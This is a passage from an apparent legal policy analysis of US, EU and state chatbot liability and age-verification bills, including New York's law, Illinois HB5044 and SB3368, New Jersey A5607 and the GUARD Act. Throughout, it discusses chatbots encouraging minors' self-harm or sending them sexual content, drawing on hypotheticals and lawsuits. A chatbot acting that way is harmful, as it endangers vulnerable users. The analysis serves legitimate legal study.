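The $0 in the table covers only the people who pass. The 185,000 flagged users get a restricted version, and if that version produces a listed output, the operator has no permitted determination of adulthood to rely on. If each flagged user has 200 conversations a year and the filter fails in one of every 100,000, there would be 370 failures a year and up to $9.25 million in penalties. If flagged users bring in $4 each, or $740,000, the operator would do better to close their accounts.

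The Business Council of New York State predicted something like this in a May memo, arguing that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026)). The council represents companies that would have to comply, and "ban" is too strong a word for operators that have good filters or face a lenient attorney general. But the bill does give operators an incentive to exclude minors, which comes from its strict treatment of outputs rather than from the age check. California's "reasonable measures" standard largely avoids that incentive.

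### People who cannot or will not pass

New York's bill requires more than one method, so the 90,000 flagged adults can try again with another. This is particularly valuable for people without documents. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that more than 7 million adult American citizens had no unexpired government photo ID. But young adults have the most trouble with face estimates and the shortest financial histories, so someone who fails one check may well fail the next.

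A second method also gives flagged minors another chance to pass. If it wrongly passes 2 percent of the 95,000, another 1,900 get in and the total rises from 5,000 to 6,900. A regulator that measures each method separately will miss this increase, so it should measure how many minors get through when they can try every method available.

Some adults will refuse age checks, and they have reasons. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that hackers who attacked a contractor may have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to contest decisions about their age. New York's deletion rule would have made such a collection much smaller if the contractor had obeyed it, but the rule can't reassure users who don't believe the company will delete their data.

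These adults may also have a constitutional objection, since most of New York's list is not sexual and *Paxton* may not reach it.

Determined teenagers will find ways around age checks. In 2025, British users got past Discord's face check by showing it a video-game character. It would be simpler to have an older sister take the check. New York's bill requires interim methods only to "reasonably guard" against circumvention, so an operator whose check catches the video-game character but not the sister has probably complied.

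Virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user seem to be in another state, are a greater problem for the operator. The chatbot law exempts users who are physically outside New York, so a teenager in Brooklyn who uses a VPN is still covered. If an operator checks only people whose connections look local, it will miss her, and serving her is a violation. The safe course is to check everyone in the country, which would apply New York's rule to adults in states that never adopted it.

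### Where users go instead

Laws on pornography sites offer the best evidence of how people respond to age checks, because many American states have passed them since 2022 and only some sites complied. A 2025 study by David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states with and without such laws. Searches for the largest site that complied, in many states by blocking access altogether, fell by 51 percent. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48 percent, and searches for VPNs rose by 24 percent.

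These figures count searches, not visits, and don't separate minors from adults. Many of the people who moved were probably adults who disliked being asked for identification. A 13-year-old who came across an age check by accident may have given up. Still, the pattern is strong enough that a legislature should expect some users of a compliant chatbot to leave for one that doesn't check ages and may also have weaker filters.

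An age check can reduce total harm even if some of the minors it catches move to an unrestricted rival. If the restricted version prevents 90 percent of the harm a minor would otherwise suffer, and the rival is twice as harmful as the original service, the check reduces total harm as long as fewer than about 47 percent of those minors move to the rival. If the rival is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 23 percent. Nobody has measured these quantities for chatbots. Attachment may make displacement worse than with pornography, because a teenager who has spent months with a particular character will look hard for a replacement. But attachment may reduce displacement if the character exists only on the original service.

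Enforcement against the rival would help more than any improvement to the check. New York's attorney general can sue companies outside the state, but collecting from an anonymous operator abroad would be harder. A teenager with a capable computer can also download a model that has no operator.

### Stopping at the approved method

As the earlier cost comparison showed, a complete verification defence gives an operator no financial reason to look for minors its check missed. In New York, looking could also create a legal risk. Suppose the operator in the invented example runs a program over the conversations of users who passed the check, and it flags 6,000 accounts, half of them belonging to minors. If those flags amount to actual knowledge, the operator can't leave the 3,000 minors' access unchanged. Ignoring them could cost $75 million, at $25,000 each, while an operator that never ran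 the program owes nothing. An operator that acts on the flags faces little legal risk, but it must also restrict 3,000 adults who have already proved their age, and many will complain or leave. A company that cares mainly about its exposure under this law would therefore verify users' ages once and not look for minors afterward.

California's device-signal law partly addresses this problem by barring a developer from wilfully disregarding its own clear and convincing information that a user's age differs from the signal (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856*). Under that rule, a girl whose phone reports that she is an adult, but who has told the chatbot five times that she is 14, should not count as an adult. However, the rule covers only information the company already has and does not require it to seek more.

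New York's attorney general could go further by rule, for example by approving a method only for operators that retest it each year, publish how many minors get through, and recheck accounts that show clear signs of belonging to a child. Retesting would matter most, because teenagers share ways around a check as soon as they find them. A method that catches 95 percent of minors in January may catch far fewer by summer, and under the law as written an operator could keep relying on it until someone withdrew the approval.

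Ordinary lawsuits give operators some of the incentive that the New York law does not. The law does not bar negligence or product claims, so a harmed girl's family could still argue that the operator should have noticed her age after she passed the age check. The operator would reply that it used a method the state had approved. Complying with a regulation is usually evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof, and a jury might give little weight to a selfie taken at sign-up after reading months of her messages about ninth grade.

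## Liability despite all reasonable care: the Illinois and New Jersey chatbot bills

Illinois House Bill 5044 would make a chatbot provider liable for any injury it causes a user through its chatbot, even if the provider took all reasonable care. The liability would be civil, and the bill creates no crime or fines. In New York, by contrast, an operator that uses a permitted age check owes no penalty for the minors who get past it.

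Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) in February 2026. The bill defines a chatbot as any automated system that generates text, audio, images or video in a way that simulates conversation or other dealings between people. A provider is anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot, which covers both developers and operators. A user is any natural person, "regardless of age". An injured user could sue for actual damages, an injunction and legal fees.

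The girl in the opening example would not have to prove that anyone knew her age or what the chatbot was telling her. The same is true under the injury section of the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

The bill has made little progress. The House returned it to the Rules Committee on March 27, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026), though supporters and opponents were still submitting testimony in early May. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

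New Jersey's Assembly Bill 5607 contains a similar rule but is much longer. Three Assembly members introduced it on October 5, 2026, and a committee approved it on October 19 by five votes to one, with one abstention. It is now before the Appropriations Committee, Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. The bill covers general assistants and customer service bots as well as companions. Pizarro (2026) reports in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* that one member who voted yes admitted to reservations, and that questions remained about the bill's geographic scope.

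Both bills are based on a model bill published in January 2026 by three advocacy groups: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. New Jersey's bill also includes the model bill's privacy rules and its requirement that providers assess their chatbots every month for risks to users. The state could seek $5,000 for each violation.

The monthly assessment would stop a provider from remaining unaware of problems by not looking for them. But the bill also forbids providers from keeping a user's chat log for more than two years unless another law requires it. New Jersey generally lets a person injured as a child sue until she is 20. If the girl was 14 when the messages arrived, the provider would normally have to delete them by the time she was 16. She could download them first, but a 14-year-old is unlikely to think of that. The model bill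 allows ten years.

### Must the user prove a defect?

Under ordinary product liability, a manufacturer can be liable however careful it was, but only if its product was defective. A cook may have a claim if his knife snaps at the handle, which is a defect, but not if he cuts himself because the knife is sharp.

The wording of HB5044 resembles section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of American tort law. Section 402A makes a seller liable even if he took "all possible care" and had no contract with the user, and HB5044 has close equivalents of both clauses. But section 402A applies only to a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. HB5044 does not mention a defect or set any other condition in its place.

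A judge could read the omission in two ways. The bill deems chatbots to be products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions", which suggests that the usual law applies, including the need for a defect. But it also makes the provider liable for "any injury" and imposes a duty to ensure that no injury occurs, which suggests that no defect is needed. Those provisions would add very little if ordinary product law governed, and courts try not to treat a legislature's words as redundant.

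The model bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), supports the literal reading more strongly than HB5044 does. It states the duty and the liability first, then adds the clause about products as a separate point. HB5044 puts the products clause first, so it seems to govern the rest. An Illinois court would probably require a defect, if only because the alternative is so drastic, but operators could not be certain of that. A New Jersey statute makes manufacturers liable only for products that were not reasonably fit, suitable or safe. A5607 refers to "a product liability action", which points to that statute, but it also adds its own duty to prevent injury, so it is unclear whether that bill requires a defect either.

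Suppose a boy asks a chatbot how to get fit, receives a sensible running plan and breaks his ankle on the second run. If the bill requires a defect, he has no claim. Read literally, the bill may give him one, because he was injured while following the chatbot's advice and the provider's care is irrelevant. Liability for good advice would also raise the First Amendment objection described earlier. A legislature that wants strict liability for chatbots should therefore add the word "defective", which would do little to weaken injured children's claims and would save judges from guessing whether a defect is required.

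They would still have to decide what makes a chatbot defective. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a debate over whether to judge AI systems by their average performance, their inherent risk or the user's degree of control. Average performance seems the wrong test for a child's injury, because a chatbot that comforts 9,999 distressed teenagers and urges one to kill herself still has a good average, as does a car whose brakes fail once in 10,000 journeys. Comparing the chatbot with a feasible alternative is more useful. An expert could run the same 1,000 simulated conversations through the chatbot and through a version with a different safety setting. If the original encouraged self-harm in 12 conversations, and the alternative did so in none and was still useful, the girl would have good evidence of a defect without anyone having to explain what happened inside the model.

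### Bills that ask for something more

Another Illinois bill makes liability depend on missing safeguards or on what an operator actually knew. Senator Sue Rezin introduced SB3368, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), in February. It requires the operator of a companion chatbot to use "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to stop the chatbot from promoting self-harm. The operator must also detect users who express thoughts of self-harm, shut them out for at least 24 hours and show them how to reach a crisis service. An operator that fails in these duties is liable to a user who self-harms partly because the chatbot encouraged or helped them.

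The bill goes further for minors by requiring the operator to use reasonable methods to find out which users are under 18 and to get a parent's consent before serving those it identifies. If the operator neglects either duty and a minor hurts herself at least partly as a result of the chatbot, the operator is "strictly liable".

The girl could probably use this section, because a typed birth date is unlikely to count as a reasonable method once the attorney general writes the accuracy rules the bill requires. She would not have to show that a better filter existed. If she had passed a proper check by using her sister's identity card, she would have to rely on the bill's other grounds. An operator that checks properly therefore avoids strict liability under this section.

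SB3368 also makes an operator liable, whatever safeguards it has, if it has "actual knowledge" that its chatbot is promoting self-harm. That seems fair when a manager has read the transcripts and done nothing. But if an operator's own tests show that the chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in 10,000, a plaintiff would argue that the operator now has actual knowledge and that its safeguards no longer protect it from liability. An operator that never ran the tests would keep that protection. The bill requires operators to look for vulnerabilities, but it doesn't make them liable for failing to do so.

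New York's S5668 follows the same plan, as BillTrack50's summary in *NY S05668* (2025) shows. It advanced to a third reading in the state Senate in March 2025 but never got a final vote, and it has been back in committee since January 2026. Its sponsor announced in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025) that provisions from it and a related bill had become law through the state budget.

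In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let injured people and government lawyers sue the developer of an AI system in federal court for a defective design, an inadequate warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. According to UIC Law Library, an operator would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A companion app that gives another company's model a seductive personality could well count as having modified it.

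Unlike HB5044, the AI LEAD Act still requires a defect, though it applies regardless of the developer's care. A developer need not warn of an open and obvious risk, but the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to a user under 18, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. The presumption depends on the user's real age, not on anyone's knowledge, so a false birth date would not remove it.

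The European Union has come closest to putting such a rule into force. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the product's ability to keep learning and the needs of the people it is meant for, so a companion chatbot designed for teenagers has to be safe for them. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm.

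The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may limit this defence. The test is objective, so a company that could have found the defect by testing cannot use the defence because it failed to test. Under HB5044, it would not matter whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

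The directive leaves a serious uncertainty for chatbots because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, giving the content of e-books and media files as examples. A company could argue that a harmful reply is information. A claimant would answer that the fault lay in the software that generated the reply. The court in the Florida case *Garcia* distinguished an app from its content in the same way.

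### NetChoice's objections

The groups behind the model bill argue that chatbots are "products, not people", and that a company should be liable for one that harms somebody, as it would be for a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open. They chose to cover every user because lawsuits describe serious harm to adults too. EPIC (2026) told Illinois legislators that HB5044 would bring justice to people who had suffered severe harm.

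NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, opposed the Illinois bill on several grounds, including that it is impossible to predict every way a chatbot can fail. It argues that a brake pad stays the same after manufacture and fails in ways an engineer can foresee, whereas a chatbot changes with updates, and the same reply may help one user and hurt another.

That is true, but it doesn't distinguish chatbots from other products as sharply as NetChoice suggests. A bottler can't predict which bottle will explode, and strict liability developed partly for such cases. The girl is even less able than the company to predict what the chatbot will write. The provider controls updates, so they are a poor reason to excuse it. NetChoice's point about context is better. If a reply would be harmless or helpful to nearly everyone, it would be unfair to call it defective because one reader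 reacted badly, unless the system had enough information to detect her condition. This supports making liability depend on a defect, which NetChoice could have asked for instead of rejecting product liability altogether.

It also argues that negligence and fraud law already cover real wrongdoing. The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI show that existing law can put companies under pressure. But a family alleging negligence must establish what careful developers do, which is hard in a young and secretive industry. California has taken a middle course. Since January 2026, it has barred AI companies from defending a civil suit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*.

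On causation, NetChoice asks whether a provider would be liable if a user ignored warnings or suffered harm unrelated to the system's design. The bill requires the provider to have caused the injury through the chatbot's use, which excludes harm unrelated to the chatbot. Ignored warnings are a harder case because the bill does not address the user's own conduct. In ordinary product cases, Illinois courts reduce damages when a user misuses a product or knowingly accepts its danger. They might do the same here, though they should be slow to reduce a distressed 14-year-old's damages on those grounds.

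The definition of a chatbot includes language tutors, video game characters and a shop's returns assistant. California excluded several of these from SB 243, and Illinois could copy its list. The association exaggerates when it complains that the definition could also cover playlist descriptions and spoken directions, since neither simulates a conversation.

Finally, NetChoice warns that companies will avoid building AI applications rather than face unlimited liability. This happened with childhood vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American market. In 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation programme, financed by a tax on each dose. Vaccines are unusual because their benefits to society far exceed what the manufacturer earns. A homework helper may share this feature to a small degree, and a romantic companion for 13-year-olds much less, but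 HB5044 treats them the same.

### A duty of reasonable care

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care on developers and operators, requiring them to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. Companies would have to show that they took reasonable care by testing their chatbots for child safety and publishing the results. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026), the group's policy director, argues mainly that lawsuits come after a child has been hurt, while a statutory duty applies before release. Congress took that approach with cars and consumer products.

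Supporters reply to critics that safety rules did not destroy the car or toy industries, and that published crash ratings gave carmakers a reason to compete on safety. They also argue that small firms need not fear the duty, because it requires only what is reasonable and a court would probably expect less of a start-up than of a large company. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn both contain similar duties.

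The comparison with cars supports strict liability at least as much, because American carmakers have faced strict liability for defects since the 1960s and have survived that too. Leniency towards small firms is also a doubtful advantage, because a little-known companion app may be more dangerous to a child than ChatGPT. A firm that can't afford to test its product with simulated teenage users perhaps shouldn't offer it to teenagers.

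The proposal is better than ordinary negligence law in one respect, because a company could not plead ignorance of a risk that the required tests would have revealed. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Under the proposed duty, OpenAI would probably have had to look for that failure and fix it before release.

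The table shows what the girl would have to prove under each rule, besides the fact that the chatbot caused her injury.

| Rule | What else she must prove | The company's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| HB5044, read literally | Nothing | The chatbot did not cause the injury |
| HB5044, if it requires a defect | The chatbot was defective | It was as safe as it could reasonably be |
| SB3368 | A missing age check or safeguard, or actual knowledge | It used reasonable methods and did not know |
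| AI LEAD Act | A defect, an inadequate warning or a broken promise | It was reasonably safe and carried proper warnings |
| EU directive | A defect, which the court may presume | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
| Statutory duty of care | The company failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm | It took them |

The difference between a defect and a lack of reasonable care can be small. When the complaint is about design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether a careful company would have adopted it. Strict liability helps the girl most when the design was sound but the version she used malfunctioned, for example because a filter failed to load. She could then win without proving that any engineer was careless.

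### Did the chatbot cause it?

Under all of these rules, the provider can still dispute causation, which may be the main issue in a case of self-harm. The girl must normally show that she would probably not have hurt herself without the chatbot, or at least that the chatbot was a substantial factor.

Statistics alone will seldom be enough to prove that a chatbot caused a particular injury. Suppose that 10,000 of an operator's teenage users would hurt themselves in a year anyway, and that the chatbot raises the number to 12,000. It has caused 2,000 of the injuries, so the chance that it caused any particular one is one in six. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would reject all 12,000 claims if they rested on these figures. If the chatbot raised the number to 21,000, the chance would be 52 percent, and the operator could owe damages to all 21,000 teenagers, including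 the 10,000 who would have hurt themselves anyway.

The girl therefore needs evidence about herself, and the log of her conversations is the best source. Her case would be stronger if she had never mentioned self-harm before the chatbot did, if it had described the method she used, or if she had acted minutes after a message urging her on. The company would look for earlier injuries, bullying at school, a family crisis or similar conversations elsewhere. When the family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, OpenAI responded that he had been at risk for years and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. An earlier illness would not necessarily defeat a claim, since a defendant who makes a vulnerable person worse is generally liable for the worsening, but the jury would have to separate that worsening from the earlier illness.

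It is harder to prove that a chatbot caused an injury by failing to say something. If the complaint is that it never displayed a crisis number, the girl must show that she would probably have called it and that the call would have helped. Common Sense Media's findings could support a claim that the product was unsafe, but they wouldn't show what the girl would have done.

A lawsuit over a user's suicide faces another obstacle, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions for defendants such as hospitals that have taken charge of a patient. In *Turcios v. DeBruler Co.* (2015), a man killed himself after his landlord began demolishing the building while he still lived there. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the family's wrongful death claim, reasoning that a suicide breaks the chain in all but rare cases.

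HB5044 does not mention the rule that a suicide breaks the chain of causation. A judge could easily read that rule into the word "causes", and the bill might then fail in the suicide cases that prompted it while still covering lesser injuries such as a broken ankle. A family could argue that a suicide is foreseeable when the chatbot has been discussing it with the user for weeks, and that is a strong argument. But the legislature could make it unnecessary by providing that a user's suicide does not break the chain if the chatbot encouraged or assisted it. SB3368 comes closer to this, since it deals expressly with self-harm and makes the operator liable if the chatbot was responsible "in whole or in part".

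### Section 230 and federal override

Even if a family proves all this, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act might still bar its claim. The federal statute prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from someone else, and it overrides inconsistent state law. UIC Law Library records that opponents of the AI LEAD Act rely on it. Illinois and New Jersey can't create an exception to Section 230 because that would require a new federal law.

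Section 230's protection covers only information provided by "another" source, and the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a source of it. A company whose model composes a message to a minor is at least partly responsible for creating that message. At oral argument in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated material might fall outside the protection for this reason, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide the point.

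The company has a better argument when its chatbot quotes a web page, or when another user wrote the character that the girl was talking to. An operator that rents its model could argue that the words came from the developer. That argument would probably fail if the operator wrote the instructions that shaped the chatbot's personality, but it might succeed for a shop that merely installed a standard assistant. Complaints about design are safer for the family. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the claim did not depend on anyone's message. A claim over a missing age check is similar.

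Congress could also override state AI laws directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year freeze on enforcing them. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told advisers to draft a statute that would override such laws, except those on child safety.

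An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the immediate threat to these bills is litigation. But the order's exception for child safety matters if Congress considers overriding state laws. HB5044 and A5607 protect users of all ages, so a child wouldn't have to prove what anyone knew about her age. That breadth also makes the bills harder to defend as child safety laws than SB3368's section on minors. Their sponsors could reduce the risk by adding a separate clause for injuries to people under 18 that would survive if a court struck down the rest or Congress preempted it.

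### When the provider cannot pay

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and also blamed high development costs. The collapse therefore cannot be attributed to lawsuits alone.

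Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's technology, subject to an auction. If the sale brought in only that amount and creditors were owed $50 million, they would receive at most 40 cents on the dollar. If injury claims added $150 million, everyone would receive 10 cents. The families could get less, because lawyers and secured lenders are paid first, or more, if the auction raised more or the company had insurance.

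*Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) summarises a report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire the technology without the lawsuits. It explains that a buyer in a bankruptcy sale can take selected assets and leave the old company's debts to the court. Disney is also hiring much of the staff, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The staff and software may therefore continue under a solvent owner while the injured users have claims against a shell company.

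The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a company with $20 million in assets has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $200 million in harm. A $5 million safety programme would halve that chance and prevent $10 million of harm on average. But the company can't lose more than its $20 million, so the programme would reduce its own expected loss by only $1 million, from $2 million to $1 million, and the company wouldn't buy it however strict the liability rule was.

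Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the company had to carry $200 million of cover, an insurer that only broke even would charge $20 million a year without the programme and $10 million with it. Spending $5 million on the programme would then save the company $10 million in premiums. If it couldn't afford even the lower premium, it would have to close before any harm occurred. Neither HB5044 nor SB3368 requires insurance.

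Mandatory insurance encourages safety only if insurers can tell safe chatbots from dangerous ones. Otherwise they must charge everyone the same, and no company can lower its premium by improving. Insurers would need age-check error rates, results from simulated conversations and records of past incidents. New Jersey's monthly assessments could supply some of this data. Early premiums would still be largely guesswork and could exclude small companies with good products. A legislature could begin by requiring less cover, but this would leave some victims of a widespread failure unpaid.

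Another way to give a harmed child a defendant who can pay damages is to make the developer liable as well. HB5044 does this by defining a provider as anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot. SB3368 excludes developers that license their technology to others. If a small companion app rents its model from a wealthy company and then goes bankrupt, the bill gives the child no claim against that company.

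Insurance policies also tend to exclude harm that the policyholder intended or expected. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay when a company knew that its chatbot was encouraging self-harm, leaving the victims of the worst-behaved companies without cover. British motor insurance law deals with a similar problem. In many cases, the insurer must pay the injured person even if the driver broke the terms of the policy, and can then recover the money from the driver.

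## Criminal bills against chatbot companies

The chatbot laws and bills described so far rely on private lawsuits and civil penalties, but Congress and the legislatures of Tennessee and New Hampshire have also considered criminal offences for chatbot companies. In their latest versions, none of the three bills allows a conviction without proof of the defendant's state of mind, as statutory rape laws often do regarding the victim's age. The federal bill requires knowledge or recklessness, New Hampshire's required direct knowledge, and Tennessee's ended up creating no crime.

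### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill went to the full Senate on May 11, and no floor vote seems to have followed.

The U.S. Senate bill *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) creates two offences, one about sexual content and one about suicide, self-injury and violence. The document shows the original text struck out, followed by the committee's replacement, which raises the fine but narrows both offences.

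| | As introduced | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be guilty | Anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available |
| Sexual offence: what the company must know or recklessly disregard | The chatbot poses a risk of soliciting or encouraging minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct | The chatbot engages minors in such conduct or erotically describes it to them |
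| Self-harm offence: what the company must know or recklessly disregard | The chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces suicide or self-injury | The chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide or injure themselves |
| Maximum fine per offence | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The original sexual offence required so little knowledge that it came close to strict liability. No filter is perfect, so any company that has tested a chatbot knows there is some risk that it will send a minor a sexual reply, and the companies that tested most thoroughly would have known this best.

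The amended version reduces this problem but does not remove it. The operator in the SB 300 example had a filter that failed about 90 times a year. If its own tests had revealed that rate, a prosecutor could argue that the company knows its chatbot does this to minors. Unlike recklessness, knowledge doesn't depend on whether the risk was justifiable. A court could avoid convicting such a company by reading "engages minors" to mean something the chatbot does regularly, but the bill would be better if it defined the phrase that way.

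In the opening example, the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone knew the girl was 14. The mental element concerns what the chatbot does with minors in general, so a company that knew children were using its romantic mode under false birth dates could be guilty without knowing about any particular child. That is an advantage over laws that protect only users known to be minors. The self-harm offence may help her less, because a chatbot that merely approved of her plan might not have solicited or induced anything. A developer that only rents its model to a companion app would probably not be guilty of either offence.

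Neither offence carries a prison term, which under general federal law makes them infractions, the lowest grade of crime. The forbidden act is making the chatbot available, so a court might treat a year of service as one offence with a maximum fine of $250,000. (Another federal statute can raise a fine to twice what the offender gained.)

The stricter part of the bill is civil. Operators of AI companions would have to verify that every user is an adult, freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check, repeat it periodically and exclude anyone it identified as a minor. A typed birth date would not be enough. The penalty is up to $250,000 per violation, and the bill specifies no mental state for it. A company that left 1,000 accounts unchecked could owe up to $250 million. But the ban on serving minors covers only those the check identifies, so a company that checked properly would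 not violate the ban by serving a minor the check missed.

### Tennessee's felony becomes a study

Tennessee's SB 1493, which Senator Becky Massey introduced in December 2025, was much harsher. The bill made it a Class A felony, punishable in Tennessee by 15 to 60 years in prison, to "knowingly train" AI to do any of eight things. These included encouraging suicide, giving emotional support, acting as a companion, posing as a licensed health professional and simulating a human being's appearance, voice or mannerisms. The bill protected adults as well as children, and people harmed by a violation could sue for actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages, according to LegiList's *SB 1493*. The original text, which PPC Land (2026) reproduces, also covered a person who developed a language model knowing it would be used to teach such a system.

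The word "knowingly" would have protected few companies, because most of them deliberately train their chatbots to sound human and respond kindly. A company that trained a homework helper to comfort a crying child, for example, would have had no good defence to the charge of providing emotional support. An article in the National Law Review objected that the bill would turn "routine design features of modern chatbots" into serious felonies. On suicide, the same word could have protected companies too well. Hardly any company trains a chatbot to encourage suicide, and when a chatbot does so, it is usually in spite of its training. Even a company that had tested its chatbot badly would therefore have had a good defence.

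On April 23, 2026, both chambers replaced the bill's contents. The version they agreed on orders a state commission to study AI and report by January 31, 2027. The governor signed it on May 22, according to FastDemocracy. LegiList marks the bill as enacted but still begins its summary with the felony, so someone skimming it could wrongly conclude that Tennessee has criminalized friendly chatbots.

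### New Hampshire requires direct knowledge

New Hampshire's SB 263 of 2025 concerned chatbots that encourage a child to engage in sexual or harmful behaviour. The original bill let prosecutors charge the owner or operator with child endangerment and let families sue. Citizens Count's summary, *SB 263 (2025)* (2025), mentions no mental state for that version, although the state's ordinary child endangerment offence requires the offender to act knowingly.

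The House then required "direct knowledge" that the chatbot was facilitating, encouraging or recommending such acts to a child. It also removed the right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general, who would first have to give the business a chance to fix the problem. The House also added an unrelated measure on evicting tenants. The two chambers failed to agree, and the bill died in the Senate. The Senate had meanwhile added the substance of the original bill to another bill, HB 143.

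Giving the operator a chance to fix the problem would have weakened the House version further. A letter from the attorney general would have given the operator direct knowledge of the problem, but the operator could then have repaired the chatbot and faced no action. If 50 children had been hurt before the letter arrived, the bill would have given the operator no reason to find out about them sooner.

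The New York and California chatbot laws described earlier rely on civil penalties, so they don't create a crime without a mental element either. Older offences can still apply to a business that uses AI. An English wine shop that sold wine to a 15-year-old through a chatbot would have the same liability and defences as one that sold it through a shop assistant. But that offence punishes the sale, not what the chatbot says to the child.

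### How a company knows something

All these bills depend on what a company knew, and a company can know things only through people or perhaps through its records. American federal courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. British criminal law has traditionally been narrower. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that only the knowledge of the senior people who represent the company's "controlling mind and will" counts, in practice a few directors and senior managers. If a junior moderator read the girl's messages, realised that she was 14 and did nothing, the company would probably have knowledge under the American approach but not under the British one. The British approach favours large companies because their directors have little to do with individual conversations.

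Sometimes each employee knows only some of the relevant facts. In a 1987 case about the Bank of New England, a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, and a federal appeals court approved that instruction.

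The same reasoning could matter a great deal for chatbots. One employee at the operator may know that the girl mentioned ninth grade, another that her account has the romantic mode, and a tester that this mode produces sexual messages in long conversations. None of them knows that a child is receiving sexual messages, but together they have all the facts. Courts disagree about this approach. In 2010 another federal appeals court, in a civil fraud case, refused to let a jury find guilty knowledge by combining pieces of knowledge that were innocent on their own. That caution makes sense if the employees had no reason to share what they knew, but less so if the company kept them apart so that nobody would put the facts together.

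Krook describes a 2024 Australian case, *Productivity Partners*, in which judges looked at a company's systems as well as its people and found that the way it arranged its business could show its state of mind. The company's college had removed safeguards from its enrolment process, leaving students with debts for courses they never took. Krook suggests that a technology company with a poor safety culture and no proper testing could also be reckless, though he accepts that the law would have to change. This approach would help most where a company had removed a protection, such as a filter that annoyed paying users, and its records showed what happened next.

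### Flags that nobody reads

A classifier, a program that sorts accounts or messages into categories, might mark the girl's account as "probably under 18" without any employee ever looking. It is not settled whether the company would then know her age. The law treats software as property, so the ordinary rule about employees' knowledge does not apply. A log is even weaker evidence of knowledge, because her remark about ninth grade may be among millions of messages that nobody has searched.

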